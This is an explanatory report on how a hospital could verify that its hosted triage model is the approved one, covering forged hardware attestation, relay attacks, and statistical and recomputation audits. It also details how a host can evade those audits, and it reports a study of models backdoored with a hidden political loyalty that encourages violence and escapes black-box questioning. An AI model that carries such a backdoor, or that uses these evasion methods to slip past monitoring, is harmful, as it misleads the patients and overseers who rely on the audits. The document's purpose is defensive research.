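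AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin say that when they reported the second step, AMD replied that no action was necessary because it depends on the first.

This reply is weak because a malicious host has no reason to keep modern firmware installed while it steals the secret. The processor's startup code, which nobody can change after manufacture, lets the host load the old version. AMD's 2021 remedy relied on verifiers noticing the old version number in the report, but an attacker who has stolen the secret can put a new number there. Shen and Qin showed the attack only on Milan, so their result is not evidence against AMD's later processors. A hospital whose host still uses Milan would do well to ask for newer machines.

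AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another flaw that administrators could exploit. In some recent Zen 5 products, an administrator could change how the chip routes certain memory traffic, which could compromise the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD issued or planned firmware updates. Customers can use attestation to check for such a fix when it changes the version in the report. For example, after AMD repaired an earlier flaw in how its processors load microcode, it noted that a customer's virtual machine could confirm the repair from its attestation report.

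### Genuine evidence from another machine

An attacker who can borrow a genuine report may not need to steal an attestation key. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, so that the hospital checks the machine while connecting to it. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have examined whether the report belongs to that connection.

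Researchers have studied two related attacks. In a diversion attack, two machines run the same approved software and the attacker steers the hospital's connection to the wrong one. In a relay attack, the hospital connects to the attacker, who passes its challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report. The hospital ends up with a valid report about one machine and an encrypted connection to another. Sardar (2026) outlines relay attacks in slides from a July meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards.

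Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet found the relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. Their post *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* reports that a security advisory from Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, confirmed the problem. The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on AMD and Intel hardware.

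The attack on Cocos AI works only if the attacker also obtains a temporary private key that the genuine machine uses for its connections. Sakurai argues that if the protected software is sound, this requires a physical attack. Sardar's slides mention two other ways to obtain the key, through a flaw in the code or through a setup in which someone outside the protected machine supplies the key while the machine is running. Sakurai treats software bugs as outside the scope of a TEE, but a hospital cannot ignore them, because a leaked key does the same damage however it leaked.

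As a remedy, Sardar's group favours including in the report a value that both ends compute from their connection's secret. The attacker's connections to the hospital and to the genuine machine have different secrets, so a relayed report would contain the wrong value. The group doubts that a machine can do this properly while the connection is still being set up. The IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation*, a working draft, says in its August 2026 version that a revised proposal for attested connections still fails because it leaves out any shared secret. It adds that attestation after setup may solve the problem.

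OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround for Cocos AI, only measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware current and checking every field of the attestation report. In August, Van Lare (2026) replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* on behalf of Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software. He accepts the finding but says the flaw lies in how some products tie a report to a connection and does not affect the hardware's root of trust. That description is fair, though he also uses it to recommend his company's own approach, in which a machine receives its keys only after passing attestation.

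More products are probably affected. In July, Sardar announced five more vulnerabilities, three of them with a severity score of 9.1. Disclosure to the vendors was not yet complete.

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD consider the interposer attacks out of scope for their products because the attacks are physical. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, observes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

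These companies disclosed the exclusion, and there is a reasonable case for it. Large cloud providers guard their buildings, and protection against physical tampering reduces speed and uses memory. But the exclusion is still a choice. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another issue outside the company's threat model, and AMD released fixes for it anyway as an extra layer of defence.

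Customers often buy the hardware for a purpose that its security guarantee does not cover. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the data centre operator for physical security, while many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting that operator. The five positions described at the beginning show where the guarantee applies.

| Position | Does the manufacturers' threat model cover it? | What the experiments add |
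|---|---|---|
| Someone who can write to stored files | Yes, for files that the measurement includes | No forgery from this position alone |
| Another customer on the same machine | Yes | None started here, but the Toronto experiments show that such a customer may become an administrator |
| An insider at the operator | No, because the operator decides which software counts as approved | The insider has no need to forge anything |
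| The host's administrator | Yes, this is the main threat that TEEs address | Forged reports on EPYC Milan; relayed reports where a service ties them to connections badly |
| Someone with physical possession of the hardware | No | Forged Intel reports and a borrowed NVIDIA report |

The exclusion of physical attacks matters little to the hospital if the attacker is a rogue employee of a well-run cloud provider who has a password but can't get into the server room. But if the host's management decides to cheat, it can send somebody in with an interposer, and the manufacturers say they don't guarantee their hardware's security against that. A forged report is also most useful to this kind of host, because a customer who trusted the host would not have asked for a report.

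### Revoking stolen keys

If Intel or AMD learns of a stolen key, it can publish a revocation, and verifiers that check for revocations will then reject the key. This is the only remedy for existing hardware that doesn't require someone to visit the machine. However, someone first has to discover the theft. A passive interposer changes no data, and a thief who uses the key sparingly gives nobody a reason to report the theft.

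Revocation may be slow even after someone discovers the compromise. Sakurai notes that somebody has to report it to the manufacturer, which may take time to act, and proposes that the organisation responsible for the machine should be able to withdraw its own endorsement at once. That works well if the organisation is the victim, but a host that stole the key from its own machine is unlikely to report itself.

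Replacing keys is less drastic than revoking a whole chip. A firmware update gives an AMD processor a new signing key, and a verifier that requires the new firmware version will reject evidence signed with a stolen older key. But an attacker with the root secret can also compute the new key, so in Milan's case the verifier would have to reject the chip itself. A host with an interposer can steal the new key after each update.

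### Better memory encryption

The lasting fix for the interposer attacks is memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time the same data is written and that detects changes. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers came close to this, with encryption that varied with every write. Intel gave this up in its server products partly for speed, and because the old design protected only 512 megabytes, whereas the new one can protect a terabyte. A large language model may need hundreds of gigabytes, so the old design would be of little use for it.

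Different attacks call for different properties:

| Property of the encryption | Battering RAM, which redirects and changes memory traffic | TEE.fail, which only watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the processor notices altered data | Makes the attack harder | No effect |
| Replay protection: the processor notices old data put back in place | Blocks the reuse of old ciphertext | No effect |
| Freshness: the same data encrypts differently each time | Removes recognisable repeats | Blocks the attack |

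Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But TEE.fail worked on fifth-generation Xeon machines, and an integrity check cannot detect an attacker who only reads memory. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer can still read it from the wires, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from one of these processors.

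*SecDDR* (2022) proposes giving memory modules their own keys. Each time the machine starts, the processor and the modules would prove their identities to each other and agree on a new shared key to authenticate the data they exchange. An interposer that altered or replayed data would cause a visible error. Customers would need new memory modules as well as new processors. The design would stop a passive observer only if the same data were also encrypted differently each time it was written.

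Existing servers cannot receive any of this as an update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through microcode. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes strong cryptography for memory as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm". A hospital signing a contract in 2026 should assume that interposers will keep working for the life of its host's machines.

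### Proving where a machine is

If physical attacks work but are hard for administrators of guarded buildings to carry out, the hospital might ask for proof that the machine is in such a building. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the chip ID of each machine it manages. The hospital carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip ID in the report matches one of these certificates. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

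This stops a thief who has broken a server in his garage from passing it off as a server at a large cloud provider. He can forge everything else in the report, but the key he stole is tied to that server's chip ID, and the provider has signed no certificate for that ID. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Sakurai says works only with Intel's TEEs. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies them. A fourth design, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a separate security chip or its software equivalent. It takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer.

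All these schemes depend on the party that signs for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. A certificate from the hospital's host would therefore prove that the machine belongs to the host, which does not help if the host is the suspect. A certificate is more useful when the host is a small company that rents its servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider can vouch for the machines and the small company cannot physically reach them to attach an interposer.

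The attack on EPYC Milan weakens these schemes even against outsiders. An intruder who takes over a machine remotely could steal the root secret of a processor inside a guarded building. Because that processor's chip ID would be on the provider's approved list, the intruder's forged reports would also pass the location check. AMD's special key for cloud providers probably would not help because, according to Shen and Qin, the ordinary key protects it on its way to the chip.

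Proof of Cloud, an alliance that several blockchain services have turned to since TEE.fail, tries not to rely on a single party. Its members keep a signed, append-only registry that matches chip IDs to physical locations. As Sakurai describes it, adding a machine requires evidence, such as members witnessing it in person or attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and then a majority vote. Sakurai objects to the cost and to the central registry. For a hospital that does not trust its host, though, the outside witnesses make this approach better than a certificate from the machine's owner.

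### Opening the case

An inspector who opens the server and looks at the memory slots could find an interposer, but only while it is installed, and a stolen key remains valid after the thief removes the interposer. Suppose the theft takes 45 minutes, as with WireTap, and an inspector could examine every server at once at a random moment in the year. The chance that the inspection falls within those 45 minutes is 45 in 525,600, or about 1 in 12,000. Including the time spent fitting and removing the device would raise the chance of detection only slightly.

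Inspectors can open only some of the machines. If one server out of 5,000 has a permanently fitted interposer, an inspection of 50 has a 1% chance of finding it. If the thief worked on a server at home, the chance is zero. BadRAM left even less to find because it used no interposer. The attacker needed only a single period of access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment to change the data that the module reports about its own size.

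Tamper-evident seals are more promising than visits alone, because a broken seal stays broken until the next inspection. An independent party would have to seal each server before the host could get inside it, record the server's chip ID, and return to check the seal. The hospital would then pay for guards, witnesses and repeat visits on top of the hardware protection. Someone independent would also have to be present whenever the host replaced a faulty memory module.

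## Trials of judging a model by its answers

A host that forges its hardware reports still has to send the hospital real answers. Researchers have tried to tell from a service's answers whether it is running the promised model. Their results depend heavily on whether the verifier has a clean copy of the model to compare against.

If the hospital has a clean copy of the model, it can compare the copy's urgency categories with those of the deployed system, as in the earlier sampling examples. Free text is harder to compare because the approved model may word its advice differently each time it receives the same request. One unfamiliar wording is therefore weak evidence of tampering, so most tests compare batches of answers.

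### Comparing two batches

In a method called model equality testing, the verifier sends the same questions to the service and to the clean copy and measures how far apart the two batches of answers are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k* be a score for how alike two answers are, let *x* and *x′* be two answers from the clean copy, and let *y* and *y′* be two answers from the service. Then

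MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over many pairs. The first two terms measure how alike answers from the same source are, and the last measures how alike answers from different sources are. If both sources are the same model, the terms cancel.

Suppose the only possible answers to a question are "urgent" and "routine", and *k* is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise. The clean copy returns "urgent" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the clean copy then match 68% of the time, two from the service 52%, and one from each 56%, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. For longer answers, *k* can count the positions at which two answers have the same token.

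Chance alone will make the result differ a little from zero. To find out how much, the verifier can mix the two batches, split them at random many times and recalculate the result each time. If the real split gives a larger result than 95% of the random ones, the verifier raises an alarm.

This method works best with several answers to each question, and a host may notice when a customer repeats questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service per question, so the hospital could use its patients' ordinary requests. The verifier generates a set of answers to the same request on the clean copy, scores them along with the service's answer, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. If its answers keep ranking near one end, the service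 differs from the clean copy in some way.

The rank test detected several kinds of change, including jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning (further training that makes a model more willing to do damage), better than earlier methods. These trials are closer to malicious tampering than most in this field, which is mainly about hosts that save money by serving a cheaper model. But in such a trial, the fine-tuned model answers every request.

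### How a host can spoil the comparison

The simplest evasion is to replace the approved model for only some requests. If a host does this for a fraction ρ of requests, the MMD² between the service and the clean copy is ρ² times its value under complete substitution. In the example above, substituting 10% of answers reduces it from 0.08 to 0.0008, because the service answers "urgent" 78% of the time instead of 80%. In a batch of 200 answers, chance alone typically moves that share by nearly 3 percentage points.

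A host can also recognise test questions and answer them with the approved model. Many tests use unusual questions, such as asking the model to flip a coin, name a random number or say who made it. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple text classifier that recognised 98% of such questions while wrongly flagging only 1% of real users' requests. Asking a model its name is useless even without such a filter, because DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and a suitable system prompt made every substitute claim to be the model it was replacing.

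Finally, a host can withhold information that would help detect a change, such as the probability the model gave each token. Some services report this, usually as a logarithm. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and track the average log probabilities over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. To use this method, the hospital would need a record from a time when the service was sound, but not the model's weights.

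Such high sensitivity makes the method good at detecting changes made by a careless or merely secretive host. But a malicious host can stop reporting the probabilities, or report the approved model's probabilities while an altered model answers patients.

### Finding a few substitutes among many genuine answers

In *API-TAIL*, Mei and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test for hosts that mix models and reveal only text. The test looks for individual answers that the approved model would have been very unlikely to write, rather than a small shift in the average.

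The verifier runs each answer through the clean copy, which gives a probability for every token. For the token at position *t*, let sₜ be its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and let Hₜ and σₜ² be the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model itself would produce there. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose an answer has four tokens, and at each position the approved model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. An answer with one unlikely token scores 1.0, one with two scores 2.7, and one with three scores 4.3. The approved model would use three or more unlikely tokens in about 1 answer in 270. The test counts the answers in a batch that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

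It is hard to decide how many mismatched answers are too many because honest hosts run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens), penalize repetition, or insert a default system prompt, usually without telling anyone. A verifier who compares them all with one reference will falsely accuse some of them.

Mei and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first find the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out to zero and apply it to the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings. Then they generate answers on their own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, find the count that each configuration exceeds in only 5% of simulated audits, and use the highest of these counts as the threshold. Without the first step, the test's power to detect substitution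 fell to zero in three of the four main trials. When they left the repetition penalties out of the second step, the test flagged the model developer's own service in up to 27% of audits in one trial.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that they classed as honest, each offering Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it through a router called OpenRouter. They required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every service. The highest rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. However, they classed the services as honest based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of whether the services obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the machines, so a host that lied consistently could be among the 26.

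The researchers measured detection by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from their own copy of the approved model. The table gives the detection probability for Qwen3.8-27B when the substitute writes 10% of the answers.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different family | 100% | 100% | 100% |
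| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that collecting more answers does not always help. Even with 400 long answers, a quarter of them written by this substitute, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Apparently, almost nothing in long text from the approved model's predecessor on that platform is improbable under the approved model. Yet the same release was fairly easy to detect when an outside host served it, so a detection rate measured on one deployment may not apply to another.

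Repeating an audit improves the chance of catching substitutes that the test can detect. If one audit has a 69% chance of detection, five independent audits have a 99.7% chance. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely. A service with a 6.9% false-alarm rate per audit has about a 30% chance of at least one false accusation in five audits.

Mei and colleagues also tried model equality testing and the rank test, with thresholds strict enough to allow for the same range of honest settings. Neither test ever detected 10% substitution in 200 short answers. Mei and colleagues were comparing these tests with their own method, and had to adapt both. But model equality testing also failed in a separate trial with sampling closer to its original design, even when a quarter of the answers came from a substitute. This failure would be expected if the test's signal shrinks with ρ².

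The trials included changes to the service other than substitution. One host openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Hosts that had quantized the model to about 4 bits per weight (stored its numbers less precisely to save memory) nearly always passed on short answers. On long answers, the test flagged them at rates from 0% to 53%. The hospital could hardly tell from this test whether it had received the precision it paid for, though it might not mind a small loss.

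An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The hospital could avoid the fees by running the audit on answers it had already received.

### Conversations that change hands

A relay between the hospital and the model's provider could save money and be harder to spot if it sent the start of each conversation to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers' software usually resends the whole conversation with every message, so later messages cost more. In the eight-turn conversations that Tian studied, switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

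When a cheaper model replaces the genuine one after several replies in a conversation, it picks up the style of those replies. A text classifier trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek's model 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when that model took over from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Detection of Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, fell from 87% to 54%. The classifier lost little accuracy when GPT-6.1 Sol was the genuine model.

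Tian traced the effect to style by changing the earlier replies while keeping the next question the same. When another model restated those replies in its own words, the substitute's answer moved back towards its usual style. When a third model rewrote them, the answer moved towards that model's style. Retraining the classifier on conversations in which one model had taken over from another helped mainly with substitutes already in its training data, so the verifier would need to know in advance which cheaper model to expect.

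Requests for coin flips and random numbers still exposed every substitute, because style hardly affects the choice of a number. But a genuine model's choices also changed in long conversations. Google's Gemma-3-27B, asked for a random digit, chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A verifier who checked answers from long conversations against reference answers from fresh ones would have wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma every time. With reference answers from fresh conversations, model equality testing wrongly rejected each of the nine models in the trial 55% to 100% of the time.

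The remedy is to give the reference model the same conversation. In Tian's test, called LINEUP, the verifier sends the full conversation so far to a trusted source of the genuine model, collects *m* replies, and ranks the suspect reply among them by how much each resembles the genuine model's writing. Leaving ties aside, the result is

u = (number of reference replies that look less genuine + V) / (m + 1)

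where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the suspect reply is genuine, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds however crude the measure of resemblance is. Several low values in one conversation suggest a substitute.

In trials on two closed models, Sonnet and Sol, the test used four references for each of four replies. It detected 81% of conversations that had been switched to another model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones. An audit of Sonnet cost about $0.45. The references have to be recent. In an earlier trial, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. A relay with access to the verifier's measure of resemblance can also generate several replies and send the one that scores highest. In trials on open models, choosing the best of eight replies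 lowered detection from 90% to 78%.

For a closed model, LINEUP's trusted source is the developer's official service, so it can expose a dishonest relay but not a dishonest developer. The hospital's triage model is open-weight, so the hospital could generate the references itself on its clean copy.

### From the cheapskate to the saboteur

Mei and colleagues designed their tests to catch hosts that cut costs, and so did Tian. Such a host has to replace many answers to make the fraud worthwhile. In the earlier example, a host saved $200,000 by using a cheaper model for every answer. If the saving is proportional to the share of answers replaced, the host saves $20,000 by replacing 10% of them and $20 by replacing 1 in 10,000. A test that detects 10% substitution therefore removes most of the profit, even if it misses everything below 1%.

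The attacker who alters 10 triage answers a day isn't trying to save money, and these tests would almost certainly miss him. A batch of 200 answers has only a 2% chance of containing even one altered answer, and the test by Mei and colleagues needs at least six surprising answers to raise an alarm. If the hospital correctly guessed his target and tested only the 2,000 daily requests that mention chest pain, which include all 10 altered answers, a batch of 200 would still contain only one of them on average.

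Even that one might not look surprising. Take a 100-token answer in which the model chooses between a 90% token and a 10% token at every position. Replacing one likely token with the unlikely one raises the answer's score by 0.33. If the model would have used the attacker's word there only once in a million times, the score rises by about 2.1, which on its own is below the cutoff of 3. A cheaper model can be detected because it makes many slightly odd choices across a whole answer, whereas an attacker who changes only one word makes one odd choice, though the following sentences may also look odd if they no longer fit.

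The results on fine-tuned models carry over better. If fine-tuning the triage model to plant a backdoor also slightly changes its ordinary answers, a comparison with a clean copy may detect the difference. The hospital would then learn that someone has changed the model, but not what the change does.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty without a clean copy

If someone planted the behaviour before the hospital approved the model, the hospital has no clean copy and must judge the model by its behaviour alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a known hidden loyalty and tested whether auditors could find it.

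The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The training data taught the model to be selective by including refusals in similar conversations about other politicians and in conversations about the favoured politician without extreme views.

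The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter model that Lamerton and Roger trained without the refusals showed the loyalty in 22% and 19% of these last two kinds of conversation, respectively.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that use only inputs and outputs. They asked the model directly about its loyalties. They wrote the start of an incriminating answer and let the model continue it, and did the same with a private note in which the model plans its reply. They removed the usual chat formatting, in case the model behaved differently without it. They let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They collected 30 responses with each technique for each model and level of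 knowledge. They also used Petri, an AI agent that designs and conducts its own audit conversations, for 20 conversations per model and level.

| What the auditor knows | Detection with the five techniques | Audits by Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Also, what kind of conversation activates this one | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
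| Who benefits, but not what activates it | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | Scores close to those of the original models |
| Both | Close to asking for the behaviour outright | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

The zeros come from small samples. The five techniques together produced 150 responses for each model and level of knowledge, so a true detection rate of up to about 2% per response would be consistent with finding nothing. Someone who could ask thousands of questions might do better.

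Knowing who benefits from the loyalty helped the auditor more than knowing what activates it. The last row is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because the auditor already knew the whole secret and one of the original models, which had no loyalty, also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Small models will sometimes go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is. To separate loyalty from this general compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the five techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The model showed the behaviour in 18% of responses for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for the others.

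An auditor could in principle run this comparison for every suspect. Suppose the hospital fears that its triage model secretly favours one of 200 drug companies when a patient has one of 500 illnesses. Testing each combination with 20 conversations would take 2 million conversations. If staff suspect one company, it would take 10,000, which an automated auditor could manage. So this kind of audit is much more useful for following up a suspicion than for clearing a model of all tampering.

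Lamerton and Roger's models often failed to show the loyalty, even in Petri's conversations with full knowledge. In models trained on more diluted data, it appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations. Some of the audits may therefore have failed because the loyalty was unreliable rather than well hidden. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but an auditor who found the right subject would also be more likely to see it.

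On ordinary conversations, the three main models' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 0.006 nats per token. This figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each token gives for telling two models apart. For the 7-billion-parameter model, someone who could calculate both models' probabilities would need only about 700 tokens of ordinary text to reach odds of 20 to 1. A verifier with only text and a clean copy could not do that well, because he would not know the altered model's probabilities. But the result suggests that a loyalty which survives direct questioning can still leave slight traces throughout a model's ordinary text, which a verifier could look for by comparing it with an unaltered version. Lamerton and Roger did not test this.

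### Checking where the model came from

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the models. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random transcripts from each data set and had it rate how worrying each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 transcripts with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3. These counts are small, but a single poisoned transcript among the top-rated ones could be enough to start an investigation.

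Inspecting the training data can fail too, because other researchers have built data that looks innocent and still changes a model's behaviour. It also requires access to that data, which a developer could give an outside reviewer before the hospital approves the model. But a host that secretly fine-tunes the model afterwards will not hand over its training set.

Someone who has the weights can also search them directly. The backdoor scanner that Microsoft described in February 2026 works on model files, so the hospital could scan an open-weight model it has downloaded but not one it reaches only through a host. The scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response. A loyalty that produces different advice in every conversation is harder for it to find, and a backdoor like HAMLOCK's is only partly in the file.

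An attacker can plant a simple backdoor quickly, which is one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to respond to one fixed phrase with one fixed sentence. It did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000. At first, the simple backdoor was easy to notice, because the model also produced the sentence in up to 21% of conversations without the phrase. After 16,000 examples, that had fallen to 1%. Such mistakes may expose an attacker who stops training early, but more training can nearly eliminate them.

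The hospital should therefore establish where a file came from before it tests the model's behavior extensively. If the file's hash matches the trusted reference, the hospital can focus on checking the approved version and the people who trained it. If the hospital has no trusted hash or record of the training, even a long series of normal answers is weak evidence against a narrow loyalty.

### Which changes show up in the answers

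| Change | Suitable test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family writes 10% of the answers | Count of surprising answers | Almost certain detection with 200 answers |
| The previous release of the same model writes 10% | Count of surprising answers | Detection anywhere from 0% to 69% with 200 answers |
| A cheaper model takes over during a conversation | Ranking against replies to the same conversation | About 80% detection after four replies |
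| Somebody fine-tunes the model for every user | Rank test; tracking of probabilities if the host reports them honestly | Good detection in trials, with no indication of what the change does |
| An attacker alters 1 answer in 10,000 | Any test on a small batch | Almost certain to miss it |
| The approved copy already has a narrow loyalty | Questioning the model | Little or no detection unless the auditor suspects the right beneficiary |

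To catch the attacker in the fifth row, the hospital has to judge answers one at a time, which for free text takes many reference answers. Tian proves that a test that ranks a reply against *m* references, with a false-alarm rate of α, can detect a single altered reply with probability at most (m + 1)α. Suppose the hospital accepts one false alarm per 1,000 replies. With four references for each reply, it will detect at most 0.5% of altered replies, however absurd they are. It would need 999 references for each reply before it could possibly detect every altered one. Checking 1,000 replies a day would then mean generating 999,000 answers, about ten times as many as the host sends to all the hospital's patients.

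## Trials of recomputing or proving what was run

Judging a single reply by its wording takes hundreds of reference answers because the hospital does not know which random numbers the host used to pick each word. If both sides fix those numbers in advance, one rerun is enough. The numbers normally come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence, so the same model with the same seed and request should write the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes how a verifier can replay a host's answers in this way. Replaying an answer is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, because a model can process existing text in parallel. In related work that the paper cites, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a change that Mei and colleagues' text-only test often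 missed.

A hospital with the open weights and a large enough machine can rerun the computation itself. Some customers have neither and need a way to check part of a computation that only the host can run in full.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

The methods in recent trials follow roughly the same steps:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the model, usually a hash of its weights.
2. With each answer, it sends a commitment to a record of the computation, including the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next.
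3. The verifier picks parts of the record at random.
4. The host reveals those parts, and the verifier recomputes them or has a trusted machine do so.

If the host knew before step 2 which parts the verifier would check, it could compute those parts honestly and falsify the rest. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, advise customers to wait until they have received all the commitments before checking anything. A host that sees checks while a long job is still running may learn which parts the customer tends to skip.

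The hashes are useful even though the suspect computes them, because each part of the computation starts from the previous part's output, and the host doesn't control the committed weights or the hospital's request. If the host falsifies one activation, recomputing the part that should have produced it no longer gives the recorded output. All the later parts still pass because they were computed correctly from the false value, so the verifier has to check the part where the host cheated to detect it.

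### Changes small enough to pass as rounding

Even an honest host's record will rarely match a recomputation exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Jin and colleagues accept a result if

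‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the recorded list of numbers, ŷ is the recomputed list, ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a list, and τ is the tolerance.

Jin and colleagues then looked for the smallest changes to activations that would flip a model's prediction. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding differences, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the changes that flipped predictions stood out. They therefore recommend using at least 32 bits to check answers, which doubles the memory that a 16-bit model's weights need.

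They add that an attacker would have little time to calculate such a change before the answer was due, but they don't count this as a guarantee. A host that wants to alter 10 answers a day could probably pass off a few extra seconds as network delay.

Replaying text with a fixed seed has a similar weakness. When two words are nearly tied, rounding alone can decide which one the model picks, so the verifier has to accept either. An attacker could therefore choose "routine" whenever a patient is on the borderline between "urgent" and "routine", and all of those answers would pass.

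### AFTUNE: recomputing one block at a time

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a system that covers both answering requests and fine-tuning. It divides a model's layers into blocks and records activations only at the edges of each block. To check a block, a TEE on the host's premises loads that part of the model and recomputes it. This keeps the weights secret, but a host that can forge attestation could also forge the result of the check.

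The fine-tuning half is useful when a hash can't be. If the hospital pays its host to fine-tune the triage model on old patient records, it can't know the correct hash of the result in advance, but it can check samples of the training.

If an attack touches *k* blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks at random, the detection probability is about

1 − (1 − π)^k

Jin and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate detection for an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 examples. Each block in the table covers four layers and eight training steps.

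| Attack during fine-tuning | Blocks checked | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10%, all where training data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Replacing every layer | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
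| Modifying 20% of the weights | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Modifying 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

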